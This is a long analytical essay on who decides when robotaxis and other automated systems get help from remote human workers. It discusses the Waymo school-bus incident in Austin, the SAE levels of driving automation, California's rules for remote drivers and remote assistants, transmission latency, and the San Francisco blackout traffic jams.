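# Attributing decisions in systems that mix autonomy with remote human assistance

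## What does it mean to say who made a decision?

Decision attribution is the task of saying which person, organisation or piece of software made a given decision. It becomes difficult when software does most of a job and a remote person helps with part of it. That arrangement is common in robotaxis (taxis with no driver on board), social media moderation, and AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as running code or making purchases. On 12 January 2026, for example, a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote worker a question about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

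These facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and they do not settle who decided to pass the bus. The worker got a fact wrong, but nothing in the account indicates that the worker told the car to go. The software set the car moving, but only after it had received a wrong answer. The distinction matters in practice because the right fix depends on whether the fault lay in the software, in the people answering its questions, or in the way Waymo had connected the two. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US auto safety regulator began to review whether an earlier software update had fixed the cars' behaviour around school buses.

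### Five questions in one

Anyone who asks "who decided?" may be asking any of the following:

- Who selected the action, out of the options open at the time?
- Who carried it out?
- Whose input made a difference, so that another input would have led to another outcome?
- Who had the authority to stop it?
- Who must answer for it, by explaining what happened and bearing the consequences?

Engineers have long distinguished choosing an action from carrying it out. In their widely used model of automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) list four kinds of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so a person may carry out an action that a machine selected, or the reverse.

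The question of who made a decision can have several answers, as an invented case shows. Suppose a hotel uses software to guard its staff entrance at night. A man with a parcel rings the bell. The software cannot determine from the camera picture whether he is a courier, so it sends the picture to a worker in another city, who replies that he is. Following its rule for couriers, the software selects "admit" and lights a green lamp, and a porter opens the door. The night manager has a switch that keeps the door locked but does not use it. The man steals a guest's laptop, and the guest bills the hotel company for it. Here the software selected the action and the porter executed it. The outcome depended on the remote worker's reply, the night manager could have prevented it, and the company is accountable for it.

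Small changes to the case can change the answers. If the software had asked the worker whether to open the door, the worker would have made the selection. If the software admits everyone after thirty seconds unless somebody objects, the worker's "yes" has no effect, although it will look like a human approval in the log. Several people also usually influence the outcome. Here they include the person who wrote the rule for couriers and the thief who bought the uniform.

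Fewer people usually answer for a decision than influence it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper on company leadership, distinguishes judgement, which many people and systems may help to form, from the power to authorise, which stays comparatively concentrated along with the duty to answer. The paper also warns that several systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing, in which case a decision with many contributors has had fewer independent checks than it seems.

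People do not keep the five questions apart very well in everyday judgement. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered a human and an AI who hack bank accounts for profit, with one giving the instruction and the other carrying it out. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause, and more to blame, in either role. The scenario involves deliberate crime, so the result may not apply well to a tired worker who misreads a picture. But it does suggest that people looking for whoever "did it" will tend to settle on a human if one was involved.

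### The vocabulary of driving automation

The vocabulary used for robotaxis is the most developed one for dividing work between person and machine. It comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, braking, accelerating, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform this whole task on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions.

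The standard sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, which means that within its set conditions the ADS performs the entire driving task and also the fallback, the response when something breaks down or the vehicle reaches the limits of those conditions. When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle by itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over.

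In principle, a Level 4 car never needs a person in order to stop safely. Several of the seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in 2026 told him as much. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, says they often design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, when a remote worker cannot be reached in time. The senator's office takes this as an admission that the cars depend on remote workers, since they have to cease operating until somebody answers. It also doubts that a car in difficulty can always pull over without guidance. Setting that doubt aside, the two positions are compatible, because a car that can stop without a person may still need one to continue, for example to pass a bus.

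J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, while the ADS keeps performing the whole driving task. In remote driving (often called teleoperation), a person elsewhere performs part or all of that task in real time. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, illustrated both with a double-parked vehicle that blocks the lane, so that getting past it means crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. A worker who steers the car around the obstacle with a joystick is driving remotely, while one who sends instructions that the car follows by doing its own steering and braking is assisting.

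Engineers and regulators disagree about exactly where assisting ends and driving begins, and one unclear case is similar to the Austin case. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, point out that J3016 makes classifying objects part of the driving task, which the ADS is supposed to perform itself, so it is unclear how to class a remote person who tells the car what it is looking at. Yet one of the standard's own examples of remote assistance is close to this. A car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. That assistant supplies a fact and arguably selects the action too, whereas a worker who only answers a question about a bus supplies just the fact. Because "remote assistance" covers both, the term doesn't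 identify who selected the action.

The label "Level 4" does not show who made a decision either. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and under J3016 that design determines the roles of person and machine, even when one of them fails to perform its role. A driver who doesn't watch the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the user who is supposed to be ready to take over. The labels therefore describe who was supposed to do what, and they are technical rather than legal.

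The standard also avoids two words that most people would use. It rejects "autonomous" because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions, and it says a vehicle that does should be considered "cooperative". It discourages "control" because the word has so many technical, legal and popular meanings that it needs careful qualification.

### Ways to divide the work

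Outside driving there is no comparable standard, but the same few arrangements turn up in robotaxis, moderation and AI agents.

In the Austin arrangement, the automated driving system (ADS) requests help from a person. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote workers respond to specific requests with advice that the ADS can use or reject. By this description, the software chooses what to do and the person only influences the choice.

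In other systems, the machine proposes an action and a person approves it. An AI agent may draft a payment for a person to approve, or an ADS may suggest a manoeuvre for a remote operator to authorise. The person can choose only from the options the machine offers, and the number of options affects how responsible the person feels. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing an automated system had one, two, four or six actions to choose from. Those with one felt less responsible than those with any larger number, but they decided faster and made better decisions. Designers who want quick and accurate approvals therefore have some reason to offer only one option, even though approvers then feel less responsible for the decision.

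How to count such choices is partly a matter of convention. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on joint research by people and AI agents, counts a person's pick among AI proposals under "human selection" in one of its tallies of who chose the final goal. The agents generated most of the options and produced nearly all of the code and text. Another author might have counted the same picks as joint decisions, which would have reduced the human share without any change in what anyone did.

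A person may instead hold a veto while the machine acts. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes what other researchers call remote intervention, in which an operator overrides the ADS without steering the car, for instance by initiating a safe stop. A veto has little effect unless its holder is watching. Waymo's remote workers do not continuously monitor the cars, so their silence about a manoeuvre is not evidence that any of them judged it acceptable.

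Sometimes the person takes over. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote workers can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. During that time the person both selects and executes the car's actions, although the software may already have left the car in a bad position. With AI agents, a takeover is the most extensive of several kinds of help. *Atria Dawn* examined 588 tasks, and people helped resolve the most consequential difficulty in 447 of them. Their help ranged from clarifying the context, through diagnosing the fault and editing part of the work, to taking over the task.

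Finally, a person may set a rule that the machine applies many times. A manager at a social platform might set a filter to remove every post with a spam score above some threshold. The filter then removes thousands of posts that the manager never sees. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* locates human authority over such decisions in an executive's earlier approval of the objectives, thresholds and permissions. It is less clear whether approving a threshold amounts to deciding every case it is applied to, especially where the executive could not have foreseen the case.

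Rules of this kind can also operate unnoticed before a choice that looks entirely human. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) discusses the example of hiring with AI assistance. A hiring manager makes the final selection and exercises real judgement, but only among the candidates whom an AI ranking let through. In the most automated version, no human sees the candidates below the cut, so the manager chooses who gets the job but has no part in rejecting most of the other applicants.

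One system can combine several of these arrangements, and the combination can change within a single trip or task. Knowing that a product has "a human in the loop" is therefore not enough to answer any of the five questions. The answers also depend on which arrangement was in force at the relevant moment.

### What distance adds

All of this would apply to two colleagues and a computer in the same room. Further difficulties arise when the person assisting works somewhere else.

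A remote worker sees only what the system transmits. Shi and colleagues describe how the vehicle encodes its sensor data for the network, and how software at the worker's desk decodes the data and may modify them again for display. The worker's input can also change on its way to the car. If a worker marks a few points on a map, for example, software may join them into a path before anything reaches the car. An investigator who wants to know what the worker decided therefore has to establish what was on the screen and whether the car received what the worker entered.

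The worker also receives information late. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists slower figures from other companies, including 300 milliseconds from vehicle to worker at Motional and a worst case of 500 at May Mobility, and warns that a worker could end up giving guidance based on outdated information. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds. If the car has already stopped, the transmission delay probably matters less than the worker's late arrival. A worker who joins only when a request arrives has to judge the scene without having seen the preceding minute, which a driver would have seen.

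Each worker also has many cars to think about. In February 2026 Waymo had roughly 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. This ratio works because most cars need no help at most moments. It also means that workers handle one case after another and have little reason to remember any of them, so an inquiry weeks later may have only the stored data to rely on.

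People at the scene also cannot see the remote worker. When a human driver passes a school bus, a witness can describe the driver and a police officer can question them. Someone on the pavement in Austin would have seen an empty car stop, wait and drive on, with no sign that a person in Novi, Michigan, had just answered a question about the bus. Senator Markey's office says the industry's use of remote workers was largely unknown to the public before its investigation.

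## Who decides when a robotaxi asks a remote worker for help?

A remote worker can answer a robotaxi's question, ask it to use a certain lane, or draw a path for it. Each kind of reply leaves a different part of the decision to the car. Most public knowledge of these exchanges comes from the companies. Waymo's *Fleet response*, an explainer from 2024, describes the basic procedure. The seven companies that Senator Markey questioned gave more details in their letters. His office released the letters as one file, which begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

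### From request to reply

A Waymo car sends a request when its ADS meets an ambiguous situation in which more context may help. According to Waymo's letter, the ADS may also send a request as an extra safeguard when it could proceed confidently without help. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean.

Software assigns the request to a free worker whom Waymo has certified for that kind of task. The worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the available feeds to see what happened just before. The 3D picture comes from the car's own perception, so it may repeat the error the worker is supposed to catch. If the software has mistaken a bus for a lorry, the picture may well show a lorry, so the camera video is a more independent check.

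In the simplest case, the remote worker answers a question. In Waymo's example, traffic cones are in an unusual pattern, and the worker confirms which lane they close. The automated driving system then works out its own route. A worker can also request a particular lane, which settles part of the route, and in the most complex situations can propose a whole path. At some companies, the car makes the first proposal. A Motional car stops and sends its plan with its request for help, and the worker approves the plan or suggests another.

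A worker who answers a question can decide as much as, or more than, one who draws a path. Suppose the software follows the rule "wait for a school bus with active signals, otherwise drive on". If a worker is asked whether there is such a bus ahead, the answer determines whether the car waits. The car can refuse a drawn path, however, if something is in the way.

All seven companies told the senator that their systems check what workers send. May Mobility's ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. Such checks compare a proposed movement with the objects the sensors detect. Waymo says it designed its ADS to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it tests this in every software release. Its letter gives no comparable example of the ADS catching a false answer to a question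 of fact. That is harder to do, because a car that could reliably detect a wrong answer would have had less reason to ask.

Often no reply arrives in time to affect what the car does. The ADS keeps driving or waiting based on the information it has, and Waymo says its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker answers. A record of a request is therefore not evidence that a person contributed anything. If the car loses all contact, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Aurora says its driverless trucks would respond to an unanswered request with a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway, and Motional may send staff to a car that nobody can help remotely.

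TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The audit provides some evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often the ADS rejects bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that the companies also refuse to disclose how often workers step in.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

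At about 7:55 on a clear morning, in daylight, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction, in the left of the two through lanes, and stopped. According to the NTSB, video evidence indicates that it was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

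The stationary Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the car on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash. Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus that is stopped with its signals active to stop and remain stopped.

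The NTSB published this sequence in March 2026 as preliminary information. Its investigation also covers similar incidents, including one two days after this one that involved a bus on a special-needs route. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which means 2027 at the earliest. As of early December 2026, the NTSB does not appear to have issued final findings or determined the probable cause.

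Nobody has explained publicly why the agent answered "No". The agent may have misjudged the picture or pressed the wrong button. Passing traffic may have hidden part of the bus. Four vehicles had already driven past, which might have suggested that the bus was not loading, though there is no evidence that the agent reasoned this way.

### Three readings of a one-word answer

One reading is that the worker decided. The car stood still until the reply came and then moved, which suggests that the reply caused it to move. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey writes that the car passed the bus after relying on the worker's incorrect information. This is probably right, but it goes slightly further than the NTSB, which has so far published only the order of events. To show that the reply caused the car to pass the bus, investigators would need to establish what the car would have done after a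 "Yes" or no answer. Waymo's cars often resolve their questions without help, so this one might have driven on anyway.

If the reply made the difference, it matters whether the worker knew what the car would do as a result. A worker who knows that answering "No" will send a car past a bus is close to choosing that outcome, unlike one who is only labelling a picture. Waymo trains and tests its workers on each type of request before they handle live ones, so the worker in Novi probably had some idea of the consequence, even though the question was only about the bus.

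Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that the ADS can use or reject. This supports a second reading, in which the software decided by accepting the answer. The senator's office draws a similar conclusion, arguing that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice.

Whether a car should reject a remote worker's answer can depend on how accurate its engineers assume workers are. In an invented example, a car's software estimates an 80% probability that the car is facing a school bus with active signals, and an engineer has assumed that workers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. If a worker answers "No", Bayes' rule gives a remaining probability of 0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99), or about 4%. If the engineer had assumed 90% accuracy, the remaining probability would be about 31%. With the same camera data, the car could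 therefore reasonably treat the question as nearly settled or as wide open, depending on the engineer's choice. Even a 4% risk may be too high when waiting takes a few seconds and driving on could kill a child.

Waymo has not published how its software weighs replies, and the software may not use probabilities this way. But some rule has to connect the worker's answer to the car's movement, and people at Waymo wrote or approved that rule. This supports the third reading, that the designer decided by making the question answerable with one word.

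The prompt's wording also supports this, because it combines two conditions. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is one but its signals are off. Separate questions would have shown which condition the worker disputed. The car could then have checked that condition against its own evidence or passed the case to a second worker. It is also unclear whether the worker could answer "unsure". Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which may discourage a second look, although it also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake.

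The objection to blaming the design is that the correct answer to the question was yes, and a clumsy question does not excuse a wrong reply. But the design can explain why one wrong reply was enough. On the published facts, the software selected the action, apparently under a rule that let one person's answer outweigh whatever had made the car stop. That is a reason to scrutinize Waymo's design more than the agent in Novi, though the judgement could change if the car turned out to have little evidence of its own.

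Waymo's earlier decision to keep operating at school pick-up and drop-off times is easier to attribute. Before the December recall, Tanya Topka, who directs the defects office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US auto safety regulator, asked Waymo about a letter from Austin's school district. The letter cited 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses and asked the company to stop operating at those times. Waymo declined, according to Koopman. Whoever is responsible for the reply of 12 January, people at Waymo had time to consider whether a car should be on that street at 7:55 on a school day.

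### When should the worker prevail?

The worker and the car can disagree, so a designer has to settle in advance whose decision takes priority. Tener and Lanir (2025) propose a rule for this in *Guiding, not Driving*. They built a clickable prototype of 175 screens in which a worker guides a car with commands such as "Bypass from Left", and tested it with 14 people who had experience operating vehicles remotely or developing systems for remote operation. All but one found such commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a car, though several wanted a steering wheel for busy junctions.

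Their rule comes from their discussion of the design, and the study did not test it. They think the worker should be able to overrule the car when the obstacle is logical, for example when the car has stopped for a shadow or is stuck behind an animal because its software won't let it cross a solid line. If the obstacle is physical, such as a wall or a deep puddle, they think the car should stay stopped whatever the worker tells it.

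This division is sensible for most stuck cars, but it gives the wrong result in Austin. The bus was on the other side of the road, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anything physical blocked the Waymo car's lane. A traffic rule kept the car where it was. Under Tener and Lanir's proposal, it seems the worker should prevail in such a case, but this worker was wrong. Their examples assume a person who knows which rule they are setting aside and has a reason for it. The agent in Novi in effect denied that there was a loading bus, rather than claiming that the car should pass one.

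For rules that protect people who may step into the road, a more cautious arrangement would let the car move only when both it and the remote worker agree that it may. This would have kept the car stopped if it had any firm evidence of a bus. However, more cars would stand in the road waiting for agreement.

Several participants were also unsure what the prototype's "Progress Slowly" command would do. One asked whether the car would move a fixed distance or roll forward and stop. Another misread the indicator of who had control and thought control had passed to the passenger. Tener and Lanir acknowledge that the static prototype made the control scheme hard to grasp, so trained workers on a live system would presumably do better. But if a worker does not know what movement a command will produce, it is hard to say that the worker chose that movement.

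### The search for a software cause

Investigators and Waymo had been looking into incidents with school buses for months before the Austin exchange, focusing mostly on the car's software. NHTSA opened the first federal investigation on 17 October 2025 with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a media report from Atlanta. A Waymo car there had stopped at a side street next to a school bus, then driven around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm and close to students getting off.

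Waymo found a cause in its code and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. With that release, a car stopping for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and had updated every affected car by 17 November.

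Waymo's explanation does not involve remote workers. If a car misjudged a bus in the way Waymo describes, the software chose the wrong action without input from a remote worker, and the people who might be answerable are those who wrote, tested and released it. The Austin incident happened differently, eight weeks after the update was complete. The car stopped, asked a remote worker for help and received a false answer. The recall therefore does not explain the incident, at least on the facts the NTSB has published.

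NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 3 December, asked for the criteria that either the ADS or remote assistance uses to determine that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also requested video of any remote assistance in such incidents and an explanation of how Waymo designs changes to the remote workers' interface. The letter defined the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the operation of the ADS. That definition arguably covers the prompt on a worker's screen, so a poorly framed question could count as a fault in the system.

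NHTSA's recall query, a review it opened in November 2026, covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also determine what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are an imperfect measure because someone first has to notice the violation. Koopman points out that so many reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

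The answer could affect which fix is needed. If cars still move off on their own because their software classifies them as being in the way, the update did not fix the original fault. If they move off after wrong replies from remote workers, the update may have fixed that fault but left a second one, which better prompts or a second opinion might address. NHTSA has not published how many of the later incidents involved a remote worker.

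### Delay and old pictures

A worker might also answer correctly about a scene that has since changed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected the companies' figures for latency, or transmission delay, and said the worker in the Austin case might have seen outdated images.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | no figure |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | no figure |
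| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | no figure |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | no figure |
| Zoox | no figure | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | no figure | no figure |

The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard sets a maximum delay for remote assistance. It also treats Waymo's longer delays overseas as evidence that distance matters. Waymo replies that the network route matters more than distance, since its two US sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay.

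Both sides of this dispute focus on transmission delay, and the figures in Waymo's letter cover only that. The whole exchange, including the time a worker needs to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 20 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, but seven metres in five seconds. When the question is about something that moves or changes, the worker's thinking time usually makes the answer far more out of date than the network delay does.

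Old pictures matter for attribution because a worker can answer correctly about what they show and the car can still do the wrong thing. For example, a worker might see a bus with its stop arms folded and truthfully answer that its signals are not active. If the arms swing out two seconds later and the car, acting on the answer, drives past, the worker did not misread the picture. Whether the car should have noticed the change is a question about the ADS, and the companies assign that duty to the ADS. Waymo says its system keeps validating suggestions and responds if the world around the car has changed. Zoox goes further and says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the worker's pictures were stale.

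Transmission delay is unlikely to explain the Austin incident. The agent was in Michigan, at one of the sites with shorter delays. The car was standing still, having stopped for a bus whose arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown much the same scene as a live one. A frozen or much older picture might have shown a different scene, and investigators would need the images that reached the agent's screen to rule that out.

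### When the answer comes too late

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car would still occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it was making the safest choice. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike that created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

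Queues of this kind can grow quickly even when nobody works slowly. In a hypothetical case, 20 workers are free for these checks and each check takes ten seconds, so together they can answer 120 requests a minute. If cars send 150 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute and reaches 300 after ten minutes. The next car to send a request then waits two and a half minutes for a ten-second check. Any steady excess of requests over capacity has the same effect.

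No remote worker decided that a car should stand in an intersection for that long, since the car's request may not yet have reached anyone's screen. The software selected waiting, but only until an answer came. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. The closest thing to a human decision was therefore Waymo staff keeping a rule suited to a small fleet as the fleet grew. They could have done so without ever considering what the rule would do when a third of a city lost power, although such an outage is foreseeable.

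In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations before Waymo published its own. The cars might have lost their wireless connection. Workers might have been reachable but unable to recommend anything the cars would accept. Or the companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests might handle overload badly, so that delays keep growing. Waymo's account fits the last explanation best. The second remains possible, and it would mean that the cars' ability to reject advice, which Waymo presents as a safeguard, had helped block the road.

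Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition, as a Level 4 system must be able to do. If the car stops there to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not, he argues that Level 3 may be the more accurate label. The fallback that Waymo describes in its letter would not necessarily have helped either. Waymo designed its cars to pull over when they cannot maintain a stable connection, but a car waiting in a queue for a remote worker's answer may still have a good connection.

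Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park. People made that decision for the whole fleet at once. The company then began sending all its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they would cross intersections with unlit traffic lights more decisively. If that change works, fewer cars will stop to request help, and remote workers will be involved in a smaller share of the mistakes at those intersections.

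## What changes when the remote worker drives the car?

In the school bus case, the car did its own driving and a person supplied one word. Some companies also let remote workers drive. If a remote worker steers the car into a fence, that worker is often the one who made the decision. But it can be hard to establish that a remote worker was driving at all, partly because the definitions overlap and partly because US crash reports have no question about who had control at the moment of impact.

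### From the desk to the wheels

Like remote assistance, remote driving usually starts with a request from the car, although a worker watching the car may notice a problem first. The worker then steers, accelerates and brakes using the car's camera feed, and software sends those inputs over the network. Software in the car translates them and passes them to the controllers that move the steering, throttle and brakes. Once the car is past the problem, the worker hands the driving back to the ADS.

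In a June 2026 paper proposing a common framework for remote operation, Shi and colleagues treat continuous watching as part of a remote driver's job. The driver has to stay with one car until the handover, whereas a remote assistant can send a reply and turn to another car.

The software may affect what happens even while a person drives. Shi and colleagues describe vehicle-side protections that can block steering likely to cause a collision or limit speed near obstacles. They also describe a setup in which the car displays a proposed path over the worker's camera view and the worker follows it by hand. The worker can deviate from the path but never explicitly chooses it. If the car hits something on that path, the worker was carrying out a movement the software selected.

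Transmission delay also matters more than it did in Austin, where the car was standing still. At 8 miles per hour a car covers about a metre in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver with that delay steers by video that shows the car about a metre behind its actual position.

### Where assisting ends

Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting from driving by where the remote worker's input enters the car's software, which they divide into three stages. In "Sense", the car works out where it is, what is around it and where those things are likely to move. In "Plan", it chooses an action such as waiting or overtaking, then a path, then a speed along the path. In "Act", it follows the plan by operating the steering, throttle and brakes. The worker is assisting if the car uses their input only in "Sense" or "Plan", and driving if the input goes directly to "Act".

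Under this test, the worker's equipment does not determine whether they are driving or assisting. In the paper's example, a car stops because it has mistaken a shadow or a road marking for an obstacle. The worker uses a steering wheel and pedals to show that they would drive straight over it. The car's software could use this input only as information that the object is harmless, and then do the driving itself. In that case, the worker has only assisted, despite using the wheel and pedals.

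An engineer with access to the code can apply this test quite precisely, but almost nobody else can. A passenger can't see where the car uses the input, and the worker may not know either, since the same wheel movement could be advice in one car and a command in another. The test also establishes only who carried out the movement, and a worker whose input enters at the planning stage may still have chosen everything the car did.

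California's 2026 rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants by what they do. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs part or all of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback, in real time. A remote assistant provides information or advice, can alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, and can give the vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks", but the role expressly excludes remote driving.

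California previously defined a single "remote operator", who monitored the car and might also be able to drive it. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department reworded its two new definitions to match SAE International's standard J3016, after companies objected that the proposed requirements did not fit industry practice. The new wording also carried over the standard's ambiguity about workers who tell a car what it is looking at.

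A company that wants to use a remote driver must identify that person to the state, which issues an individual permit. The driver must have held a licence for three years with no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, plus training and certification from the company for each type of request. Companies therefore have a reason to classify remote workers as assistants wherever the wording allows it.

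California's terms also don't seem to cover a car that someone is driving entirely from another city. A car is in "autonomous mode" when the ADS is performing the driving task, and in "conventional mode" when a person in the driver's seat is in control.

### A path, a stop and a slow crawl

Under the framework paper's test, a worker who draws a path around a parked lorry for the car to follow is assisting, as long as the car uses the path as input to its own planning and can change or refuse it. German law is similar. Shi and colleagues explain that the "technical supervisor" of a German driverless car may suggest a manoeuvre, but the car must always check it and may refuse if it would endanger someone, so they class the supervisor as a remote assistant. Germany has allowed remote driving under a separate ordinance since December 2025.

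California's wording supports calling the worker either a driver or an assistant. The driving task includes planning a manoeuvre, which suggests a driver, but excludes selecting "waypoints", which suggests an assistant. However, "waypoints" probably refers to stops along a trip, not points a few metres apart on a screen. The worker is probably better described as an assistant, because a path that the car may refuse is advice. That description would be harder to defend if the car followed whatever path the worker drew.

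Even a remote worker who only assists the car may have to behave much like a driver. Shi and colleagues warn that if the worker's path leads through an area the software had rejected, the car may disregard an object it had previously detected and may no longer avoid collisions reliably. They say the worker must then keep watching. The car is still driving, but its usual protection against a bad instruction is weaker, and the worker's attention has to make up for it. If the car hits the object, calling the worker an adviser would understate what they did.

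An order to stop fits California's definitions badly. Under the state's rules, braking in real time is driving, and so is performing the fallback. But the rules also require every remote assistant to be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there, and using a power that every assistant must have can hardly make someone a driver. The California DMV seems to have noticed the tension. Its January 2026 draft, *Express Terms*, replaced wording about an assistant who can "provide a command" to reach a minimal risk condition with wording about one who "alerts" the system that it needs to do so. The new wording makes the stop sound like the software's choice, but if the software has no discretion to ignore the alert, the worker selected the stop.

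The framework paper's answer again depends on how the remote worker stops the car. A message that makes the ADS plan and carry out its own stop is assistance, but a signal that applies the brakes directly is driving, even though the two could look identical to a bystander.

Waymo's crawling function is the closest of these cases. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it had not used remote driving, but Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* points out that the same letter describes an exception of sorts. A specially trained worker in the United States can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a travel lane. Waymo said the function "has never been used outside of training".

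In California, performing "part" of the driving task is enough to count as remote driving, and there is no minimum speed or distance. A worker who picks a steering angle and makes the car move seems to perform part of the task, so the more natural reading is that this worker would be a remote driver, even at low speed and with only a few angles to choose from. Waymo could answer that the worker only prompts the car and the ADS does the rest. Under the framework paper's test, that would be a good answer if the ADS checks the prompt and can refuse to move, but a poor one if the prompt sets the steering and throttle directly. It isn't clear from Waymo's public description which of these happens.

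The classification could affect whether a stop counts as a "vehicle immobilization", as well as the worker's permit. California defines an immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane in which a driverless car cannot continue and needs someone, who may be a remote driver, to retrieve it or drive it. A car that resumes driving on a remote assistant's advice does not fit that definition. If the crawl is remote driving, every car that needs it to leave an active travel lane counts as immobilized.

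### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

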